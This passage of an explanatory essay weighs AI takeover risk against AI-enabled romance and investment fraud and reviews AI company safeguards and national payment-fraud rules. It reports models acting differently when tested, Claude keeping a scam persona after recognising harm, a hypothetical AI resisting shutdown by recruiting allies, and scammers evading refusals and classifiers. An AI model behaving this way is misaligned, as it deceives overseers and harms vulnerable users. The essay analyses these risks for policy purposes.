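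Sceptics mostly dispute how quickly AI could gain that kind of power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. A sudden leap to superintelligence would probably require AI to automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI is far better at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones such as research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

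Christiano was alarmed partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so an AI could be very good at it and still be poor at planning a takeover. On the other hand, the rejected papers show only what agents could do when the researchers tested them, so an argument that depends on their current weaknesses can go out of date within months.

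Another sceptical argument is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a tool meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious, so AI gains influence over them slowly. But AI companies use their own systems long before hospitals do, stockbrokers began connecting agents to customers' accounts in 2026, and a system that breaks into a computer doesn't need its owner to adopt it.

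Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they trace the idea of an AI that outgrows human control to 1990s science fiction, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. The idea's origin may explain why it appeals to some people, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The strangeness of a prediction is also weak evidence against it. Qureshi points out in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) that people living 15,000 years ago could not have pictured cities of millions or flight.

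The strangeness of a prediction isn't evidence for it either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the risk of loss of control seriously. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he complains that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Christiano's figures are probably best treated as one well-informed person's guess, but the sceptics' arguments don't bring the chance close to the break-even figure. To put the chance of extinction below 1 in 80,000 a year, someone would have to be more than 99.99% confident that it wouldn't happen in a given year. Arguments about slow-moving institutions and rejected research papers can't justify that much confidence. A takeover might not kill everyone, and Christiano said only that many deaths were reasonably likely. But if one takeover in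 a hundred led to extinction, a 1% yearly chance of a takeover would still exceed the break-even figure.

### Who already works on each problem?

A serious problem may still be a poor place for extra effort if plenty of people are already working on it. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers and published Qureshi's article, has long compared problems by how large, neglected and easy to solve they are. Banks, police forces and regulators already spend heavily on fighting fraud. An AI takeover hasn't happened and so causes no regular losses, which means there is less pressure to spend on preventing one.

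An invented example shows why this might matter. If 10,000 people work on preventing fraud and 100 work on preventing loss of control, one more person adds 0.01% to the first group and 1% to the second. The first people to work on a problem usually take the most useful tasks, so a newcomer will probably achieve more in the smaller group.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree about what is neglected. They want a wide range of defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and call society's resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, people who want to cause harm will always be able to get one, and society will need defences that work however the model behaves.

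This is a good objection to putting all extra effort into alignment, but it doesn't show that fraud is neglected, because resilience includes much more than stopping scams, such as reforming institutions and preparing for lost jobs. Kapoor and colleagues were also announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they had some reason to emphasise the gap.

Some parts of each problem are also more neglected than others. Thousands of people monitor bank payments for fraud, but far fewer study what happens when a false report reaches many AI trading agents at once. A victim of Klub Romantis in Indonesia can expect much less help than an American whose bank has a large fraud department. As for loss of control, AI companies already have a commercial reason to do some alignment work, since customers won't pay for an agent that ignores their instructions.

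That commercial reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can sell a model that seems obedient without knowing whether it would stay obedient with more power. Hinton warned in Toronto that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended, and Field reports that he and Christiano called training on human ratings a temporary band-aid. Work on whether models would stay obedient is probably still more neglected than work against ordinary fraud. But the fact that banks have fraud departments isn't enough to decide between another alignment project and a study of AI-driven market panics.

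### Can people learn from what goes wrong?

Fraud happens so often that people can improve their defences by trial and error, but they might not get a second chance to prevent a takeover. If Colin's first hundred victims complain, his bank can learn what his payments look like and block similar ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes this kind of learning as a three-step cycle and argues that getting better at it makes society more resilient.

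Christiano gave some reasons why people might fail to regain control, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power. Some people would probably defend the AI in good faith.

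But people have to be harmed before others can learn from fraud, and those harmed are mostly not the ones who benefit. Her bank's better defences don't help Ruth much if her own money has gone. Society as a whole can recover from fraud, but a retired teacher who has lost her savings may never recover. People also can't learn from what they don't notice, and most victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The people least likely to complain may be the ones whose cases would be most useful to learn from.

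Some mistakes also can't be undone. For example, a company might publish an open-weight model that turns out to be very good at fraud. The model may have no safeguards, because developers don't have to include them, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out. Even if the company learns from the mistake when it builds its next model, criminals could go on using the old one for years.

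Still, people may be able to recover from the harm a tool does even if nobody can recall the tool. Nobody can recall the telephone, but banks and police have found ways to limit telephone fraud. A fraud model from 2026 will become less useful as banks learn to stop the schemes it is good at. A published model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be much more dangerous, because a single use could kill a huge number of people before anyone had learned how to defend against it.

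The contrast also understates how much people can learn about loss of control. Anthropic's incidents were early failures that did limited damage, and companies can study them much as banks study frauds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* itself includes handing control to AI decision-makers among the problems society could adapt to. If people gave up control gradually, they might have years to notice and reverse the loss.

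Companies might also draw the wrong lessons. Models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit it, as Christiano said in a lecture. A company that corrects every failure it sees may end up with a model that behaves well, or with one that behaves well only when watched. Scammers hide too, but a bank eventually finds out that money is missing. The argument from recovery therefore holds fairly well for a sudden takeover by a system that has hidden its intentions, but much less well for a gradual loss of control that people can see happening.

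### Does alignment have to come first?

One argument for putting loss of control first is that safeguards against misuse depend on alignment. A chatbot can reliably refuse to forge a passport only if its developer can make it follow rules. On this view, work on loss of control also helps against fraud, but the benefit in the other direction is small.

The argument holds for refusals but not for every safeguard. A company can ban Colin's account without knowing how to align the model, and a bank can freeze his payment without knowing that the model exists. People will also have to deal with plenty of misuse before they face a system capable of taking over. Models from 2024 could already write phishing emails as effective as an expert's, whereas a takeover would require a system able to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The earlier arrival of misuse isn't a reason to postpone alignment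 research, which may take years to produce anything useful.

Misuse could also lead to loss of control, so preventing loss of control includes preventing some misuse. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Constantin adds that Patel had mentioned researchers who used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. If beginners with AI can break into AI companies, they may be able to steal a dangerous model or the methods for building one. A careless thief could then carry on even if the company slowed down for safety.

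Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that alignment may make catastrophic misuse more likely, even though it reduces the danger that an AI will take over by itself. Someone who wants to seize power can't carry out a complicated plan with an AI that ignores their instructions, but an obedient one would give them far more power than any existing technology.

They are writing about future systems and very large harms, though they say that the same trade-off might exist in a milder form today. Colin's case shows how it would work:

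| What the AI agent reliably does | If Colin wants an honest business | If Colin wants to defraud Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever Colin asks | Runs an honest business | Defrauds Ruth |
| What Colin asks, within its developer's rules | Runs an honest business | Refuses, unless Colin gets round the rules |
| Neither | May cheat customers anyway | May fail to defraud Ruth, or may cheat someone else |

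Better alignment is good for everybody when Colin is honest, but when he isn't, its effect depends on whether the agent obeys him or the developer's rules, and whether he can remove those rules.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a criminal could often use alignment methods for his own ends, because many of them work for any goal. Training on human ratings can make a model more honest and more willing to refuse harmful requests, but a criminal with enough access can use the same method to train it to lie. Constitutional AI, a newer version of the method, replaces the human raters with another model. Its inventors warned that this also made it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering is meant to make a model more honest by changing what happens inside it, and anyone able to do that could also make it less honest.

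How much access a person has to a model therefore matters a great deal. Anyone with a chatbot account can try to write prompts that get the model to break its rules. Retraining it requires a company to offer that service, and changing its inner workings requires the model's files. Publishing an open-weight model lets everyone do all three. The trade-off is worst for these models, because a criminal benefits from all the work that made the model obedient and can then remove the part that made it refuse.

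An AI that has adopted people's current goals may not keep up when those goals change, which raises the risk of losing control. An AI that always does what its users currently want avoids this problem, but a criminal who takes it over can give it new orders. The same is true of systems that people can correct at any time, which AI safety researchers often aim for.

The evidence for this trade-off is mostly reasoning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, look at only a few methods, and don't measure how much any of them has increased misuse. Companies also have to make their models follow instructions in order to sell them, so criminals would get fairly obedient models even if alignment researchers stopped work. Further research may well help criminals if it makes a model more obedient to whoever is using it, but probably won't if it makes the model harder to talk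 out of its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for research that strengthens refusals to cause a catastrophe.

They also argue that reducing one risk need not increase the other. A model could in principle serve everyone's interests, so that no single user could turn it against the rest. The practical measures they suggest are slowing the race between AI companies, having outsiders assess models before release, making companies liable for harm and requiring them to know who their customers are. They think such measures would usually reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. They expect these measures to do more about misuse than about a sudden takeover, because society can watch and punish people who misuse AI but could not, by definition, restrain a system powerful enough to take over.

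## What can AI companies do to prevent it?

Checking who its customers are is one of several ways an AI company could stop Colin before his case reaches a bank. It can also train its model to refuse him, screen what he types, look for suspicious patterns across his account, ban him, and warn other companies about him. These safeguards rely on different information and fail in different ways:

| Safeguard | What the company works from | How a scammer may get past it |
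|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The current conversation | Leaves out the criminal purpose |
| Classifiers | The text of requests and answers | Asks only for things that honest people also want |
| Account monitoring | Everything an account does over time | Divides the work among accounts or companies |
| Identity checks | A document and a face | Uses someone else's identity |
| Bans | Accounts it has already caught | Opens another account |
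| Shared signals | Clues from other companies | Runs a model privately |

### Refusals

Developers train a model on harmful requests and reward it for refusing them. The model usually has access only to the current conversation, so it refuses most reliably when someone states a criminal purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker who was building tools to spy on people. Claude refused less consistently when the hacker split the work into small pieces over several sessions. Badhe found the same weakness when his agent spread a scam over the course of a call.

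A refusal also doesn't stop the person from going elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. A developer whose platform gave virologists covert access to Claude used software that automatically sent requests Claude was likely to refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

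### Why fraud is harder to block than weapons work

A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks any that look dangerous. Classifiers can work well on a narrow subject. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received limited help, most of it clerical.

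Hardly anyone has a good reason to make bird flu more contagious, so a company can block the subject without inconveniencing many people. Blocking the tasks scammers use AI for would inconvenience far more, because millions of people have good reasons to write a love letter, translate a message or build a web page for an investment firm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translation and website work in a "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or criminal depending on its context. Most of what scammers asked ChatGPT to do was simple work such as translation.

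Even a good classifier would therefore block many honest people. Suppose that 1,000 of every million affectionate messages come from scammers, and a classifier catches 90% of those but blocks 1% of the honest ones. It would block 900 scam messages and 9,990 honest ones, or about 11 honest messages for every scam message. A 90% catch rate is generous, since the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the romance-baiting conversations in their study.

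Classifiers have a similar problem with some biology. Two researchers used Claude to work on toxins that could lead to either painkillers or weapons, and the classifier mostly let them continue, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably tell from such users' requests what they intend, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. That is possible because there are few enough laboratories to vet, but no company could vet everyone who wants help with something as common as a love letter.

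### The dating-app network

The Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with AI personas is a good test of these safeguards, because Anthropic has described what information Claude had. The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. They didn't show that users were paying for messages, or that the studio advertised its service as fully human. No single exchange revealed the fraud, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

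Still, there were some clues in the instructions, which told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. This isn't proof of fraud, since a harmless story game might also require a model to stay in character. But in a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the conversation was harmful. In some of these, the user had mentioned a serious illness or was in acute distress, and Claude still answered as the persona.

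Better detection wouldn't have fixed that failure, because the model had already identified a problem and carried on. Developers could train models to drop a persona when someone seems to be in danger. That would protect some of the most vulnerable users, but the studio could keep charging everyone who seemed fine.

The other AI companies involved had even less evidence of fraud. The studio used a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers and score faces for attractiveness, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. None of these tasks looks like fraud by itself. Anthropic had a better chance of detecting the fraud because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and the developers' documents described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

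Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including many throwaway ones and those of its employees, and shared its findings with the other AI companies, Apple and Google. Account-level detection therefore caught the studio after refusals had failed to stop it, but by then the personas had talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic doesn't say how long the studio had been using Claude, whether the apps closed, or whether the studio moved to another model.

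### Watching the whole account

OpenAI looks for patterns in what users do over time to catch scammers whose individual requests look innocent. One Cambodian group ran fake investment chats on WhatsApp, in which about six accounts posed as an expert and keen investors. The scammers translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block before posting any of it. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its workers asked about the penalties for online scams.

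Companies can detect large groups partly through this kind of office work, but Colin doesn't do any. He might still paste in messages from forty different people and ask the AI to reply to all of them as the same marine engineer. A company would miss that pattern if it looked only at his latest request.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the about 20 months to October 2025. They included spies and propagandists as well as scammers, and nobody knows how many networks it missed.

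Monitoring also depends on having conversations to review. Some services promise business customers not to keep their conversations, and according to Anthropic, the virologists' platform used one of these services to hide what it was doing. Resellers make monitoring harder in a different way, by putting many people's work through one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Colin's forty romances would be much harder to spot in such an account.

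Monitoring for fraud reduces users' privacy. To find the few people who are inventing a false identity for a scam, a company has to store and scan everyone else's love letters, medical worries and business plans. That is easier to justify for preventing biological weapons than for preventing fraud.

### Identity checks

An identity check may deter Colin even if the company never recognises his letters as part of a scam, because the police could use it to find him. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It does this when people use certain capabilities, during routine checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. The checks apply to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic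 hasn't said what share of users that is.

A determined scammer can get around such checks with a forged or bought identity, and one who goes through a reseller may never face a check. But someone like Colin, who has no such contacts, might give up or use his real name.

The checks also exclude honest people. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital identity cards or temporary paper ones. A refugee with only temporary papers or someone whose passport has just been stolen could fail. People can try again with another document or ask for help, but that won't be enough for someone with no acceptable document.

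Privacy advocates object to AI companies requiring millions of users to provide identity data, as ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and that its supplier, Persona, keeps the documents and selfies, though Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. A large collection of passports with matching selfies would still be very useful to identity thieves. Companies would reduce this risk by asking for ID only from people who want to do something unusually risky, such as run thousands of conversations at once, rather than from every user.

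### How much does a ban achieve?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. These figures cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so the increase doesn't show that fraud grew eightfold. They also count accounts rather than people, and a single reseller can open thousands of accounts.

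Some banned users return quickly. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had been using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and when Anthropic banned them it quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Both were unusually well equipped, and there seem to be no published figures on how quickly ordinary scammers return. OpenAI says scam centres very often try to restart and change their behaviour to avoid detection. One group told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing.

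Bans can still make fraud more expensive. Suppose a new account costs Colin $20 and the company bans him after every 100 conversations. That raises the cost of each conversation from 20 cents to 40 cents. In the earlier example, his plausible story remained the better choice until a fruitless conversation cost about $12. To reach that cost, the company would have to ban him after fewer than two conversations. Bans would be more effective if each new account cost much more, which is one reason to combine them with identity checks.

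Companies also ban innocent people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about one in nine appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure measures how often Anthropic bans someone wrongly, because resellers may not bother to appeal the loss of a throwaway account, and some honest users may not appeal either.

In November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports from users, some paying $200 a month, who said they had lost years of saved conversations. OpenAI's support staff told people how to appeal but did not explain the closures or say how many there were, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) from the Chinese business news site 每经网.

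Some of the closures may have been aimed at resellers. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI had begun a few days earlier to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. The limit would make it harder for a scammer to return, but it could also affect a family that shares a card. The article describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

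### Sharing what they know

OpenAI began investigating the scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, after a lead from WhatsApp. The two companies see different parts of the same fraud. WhatsApp can see when an account contacts many strangers and when some of them report it, while OpenAI can read the scammers' drafts and their notes to one another. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. It hasn't said whether those steps worked.

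Companies have begun to share information about scams more regularly. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025) announced in December 2025 that OpenAI had joined it. Google's *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* describes a clearing house for information about scammers that Google, the alliance and another organisation had set up earlier. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists 11 companies that agreed in March 2026 to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Match Group, which owns several dating apps.

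The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* notes that the accord is voluntary. Anthropic is not on the list, though it shared information about the dating-app studio. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly labels someone a scammer and passes that on, the person could lose a dating profile and an email account as well as access to ChatGPT.

Police seem to make little use of the information AI companies hold, and a scammer who loses an account but hears nothing from the police has little reason to stop. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the same period, it received two government demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other records. It provided data in nine of those 22 cases. These figures exclude anything Anthropic gave the authorities on its own initiative, and most of the banned accounts probably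 had nothing to do with serious crime.

### Open-weight models

A company can't do any of this once someone downloads its model and runs it privately. Anthropic banned a consultant for using Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The ban didn't affect the finished system, which ran on models installed on the service's own computers.

Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities without its safeguards through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen family, which includes many open-weight models, and warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the safety problem is also real.

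Openness also has large benefits. A bank can use an open-weight model to look for fraud without sending its customers' data to another company. Researchers can examine how the model works, and no company can suddenly cut off their access. Mai and colleagues could test what models do without refusals partly because someone had published two models altered not to refuse. Open-weight models also give people an alternative to a few large companies' prices and rules.

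In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the dangers of open models should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as search engines. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They found that research at the time was not good enough to measure the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

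Under this framework, how much risk an open-weight model adds depends on which part of Colin's fraud he uses it for. If he only wants help writing to Ruth, it adds little, because a closed chatbot will write the same letters. If he wants an agent to talk to 6,000 people at once, it may add much more, because no provider could notice him, whereas a closed provider would have a fair chance of doing so. The added risk also depends on the baseline. If each new open model is only slightly more useful to criminals than the last and is compared only with that one, every release can look harmless even though the total risk has grown a lot.

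There is more evidence now, but it doesn't settle the debate. Mai and colleagues tested altered models that were too small to show what a large one could do. Britain's NCSC, which has seen attackers use cheap open-weight models, thought good security would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. Kapoor and his colleagues now put more weight on society's defences.

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed before releasing the weights, and keep them private if the results are bad enough. The developer might also leave dangerous virology out of the training data. Filtering the data wouldn't work for romance scams, because a model trained without affectionate messages would be useless for a great deal of honest writing. The case for keeping models closed is therefore weaker for ordinary fraud than for biological weapons.

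### Helping the people scammers target

AI companies can also protect people by helping them identify scams, whatever model the scammer uses. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT had correctly warned people about every scam operation in its report.

The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and one scammer's request may produce a message that reaches thousands of people. People also have to be suspicious before they ask, and Ruth trusted Mark, so she might never have thought of checking. But if she had pasted his investment advice into a chatbot before sending the £4,000, it could have warned her even if Colin had written every word with an open-weight model on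 his own computer.

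## What can banks, markets and governments do?

Ruth's bank can see that a retired teacher is about to send £4,000, far more than she usually sends anyone, to an account that opened last week, even though it never reads Colin's letters to her. Those facts are the same whether Colin or an AI wrote the letters, so a rule aimed at the payment still works as AI gets better at writing such letters. The rule also applies at the stage where scammers have the fewest alternatives, because they need somewhere to receive the money.

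The main difficulty is that Ruth wants to pay. If the bank rings to ask about the transfer, Mark may already have told her to say it is for a new kitchen. An AI agent could even coach her during the call, so better AI can still weaken checks on payments.

### Britain's refunds

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund customers whom a scammer tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can hold back up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who were too careless, though there are protections for vulnerable people.

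Making the receiving firm pay half of each refund was the bigger change. Some banks already refunded many victims under a voluntary code, but a bank that held a money mule's account had little financial reason to look for it. Now each victim who pays into that account can cost the bank up to £42,500.

Victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months of the refund rules, or 88% of their losses in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rules. About 137,000 of the 438,000 claims didn't qualify, some because they were ordinary disputes with a seller. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, uses a broader measure that includes many scams outside the rules. On that measure, refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The figure ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly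 because firms record claims differently.

Ruth would probably get nearly all of her £4,000 back if she had sent it straight to a British account in someone else's name. If she had first moved it to a cryptocurrency exchange, the rules wouldn't cover her.

### Did British losses fall or move?

Refunds help victims, but scammers still keep the money unless the rules also prevent fraud. Frontier Economics found that victims sent scammers about 21% less money in the year after the rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and small scams over goods and services increased again in 2025.

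The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that they caused the fall is that it was larger at the firms with the worst records. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with the worst records had the most to lose under the new rules, so we would expect this pattern if the rules worked. Firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway, but that probably can't explain falls this large.

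The evidence is weakest for investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Victims of investment fraud can take much longer to report it, about 18 months on average in one set of cases. If the rules reduced scams reported after six months by the same proportion, the total fall would be £91 million a year.

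Some scammers seem to have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses from scam payments abroad nearly tripled, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rules began. Many of them are also included in the data behind the £73 million fall. If the whole £39 million increase in payments abroad was fraud displaced by the rules, the net fall would be closer to £34 million. This figure is rough because the two datasets date scams differently.

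Displacement matters because the rules are expensive. Firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Refunds aren't counted because they only move money from firms to victims. A fall of £34 million would not cover the costs. But Frontier Economics expects that fraud would have grown without the rules, partly because of AI, and its calculation leaves out the distress that people avoided. The rules have probably been worth their cost, but not by a wide margin.

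Another worry was that refunds would make people careless. Firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which is some evidence against this, but not conclusive. Firms say it is hard to reject claims on this ground. Also, only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew that the rules existed, and refunds can't have made people careless if they didn't know about them.

Fraud checks can also delay honest customers' payments. British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fall mainly on payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and on customers who seem vulnerable or look like money mules. It found little sign of wider harm, and the use of instant payments kept growing. Still, a person could lose a flat because a deposit arrived late, and customers whom the bank considers vulnerable will face such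 delays more often.

Critics call the system an "expensive refund mechanism" because it doesn't stop scams at their source, according to Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026). The fall in losses is evidence against the strongest version of this complaint. But the critics are right that banks pay while the websites where scammers find their victims do not. In Singapore, Meta's three main platforms accounted for 34.1% of scam cases in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator promises to publish data at the end of 2026 on the platforms that scammers use.

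### Stopping a victim from paying

Singapore has gone further with its Protection from Scams Act 2025, which lets the police order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if the police believe that the person is about to pay a scammer. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order is a last resort, lasts up to 30 days and can be renewed up to five times. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. A minister defended the law by citing a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. An order like this could have stopped Ruth from paying even while she still believed in Mark.

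The police have hardly used the power, issuing only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk, two had reached the maximum number of extensions, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police had agreed each time. A spending limit would be less intrusive, but banks said it would require major changes to their systems, and the government has decided not to prioritise it.

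An adult who has broken no law may therefore have to ask the police for grocery money for six months. That is a serious loss of freedom, but it may be justified for someone about to hand over their life savings. It would be much harder to justify if the police issued thousands of orders, because some would go to people whose investment or partner was real.

Scam losses in Singapore fell from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they were 17.9% lower than a year earlier. Twelve orders are too few to explain this fall, and Singapore had taken many other measures, such as restricting money mules' access to new accounts and phone lines. In one trial, the police gave banks the details of known scam accounts, and for every account on the list the banks found at least one more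 that nobody had reported.

So many measures began at around the same time that it isn't possible to say which ones worked. But losses fell while AI was getting better and cheaper, so better AI doesn't necessarily increase scam losses.

Scammers in Singapore have also adapted. In at least 131 cases in 2025, they persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because gold is harder to trace than a bank transfer. A gang can send someone to collect the gold, at the risk of arrest, but this method would be much less useful to Colin if he worked alone from another country.

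### Rules that have not started yet

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, according to ANAO, the national audit office. Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, but most of these duties start only on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies could face penalties of up to A$50 million for each contravention, and victims will be able to sue them, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The government also wants companies to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, because investigating small claims is expensive, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026).

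Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion in 2025, which was 7.8% more than in 2024 but 29.7% less than at the peak in 2022, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. The new duties can't have caused the fall since 2022. If losses drop again after March 2027, Australia will need to show that they fell faster than before to credit the duties. A regulator has already obtained a A$35 million penalty from a bank for failings in scam prevention, without waiting for the new duties, as Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports.

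European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks must check that the name on a payment matches the account, and refuse the payment if the two don't match. A bank must refund a customer who paid a scammer posing as its staff, if the customer reports the fraud to the police. It must also cover losses if it lacked proper fraud prevention. If an online platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the bank can recover the refund from the platform.

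That last rule addresses the British critics' complaint, but it depends on somebody notifying the platform first. AI worsens this weakness because a scammer can use it to replace a fake advertisement within minutes of its removal.

The European rules are not yet in force. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that most of the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, and the name checks after 27 months. If they entered into force in January 2027, most would apply from October 2028, and AI will probably have changed a great deal by then.

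Ruth's position would depend heavily on where she lived:

| Place | Status in late 2026 | What it would mean for Ruth's £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Probably a refund, unless she paid through a cryptocurrency exchange |
| Singapore | In force since 2025 | Police could block the payment, but the Act gives no refund |
| Australia | Law passed, most duties start in March 2027 | Too large for the proposed automatic refund, but she could complain or sue |
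| European Union | Agreed but not in force | Probably no refund, because Mark posed as an engineer and not as her bank, unless the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate |

### Can banks use AI to find fraud?

For decades, banks have used software to look for suspicious payments, and newer AI could improve it. As with AI companies' classifiers, false alarms can easily outnumber real scams because scams are rare. Since the British rules began, about £116 of every £1 million sent by instant payment has gone to scammers. Even a detector that caught all of that money would hold up more legitimate money than stolen money if it stopped more than about one legitimate pound in 8,600.

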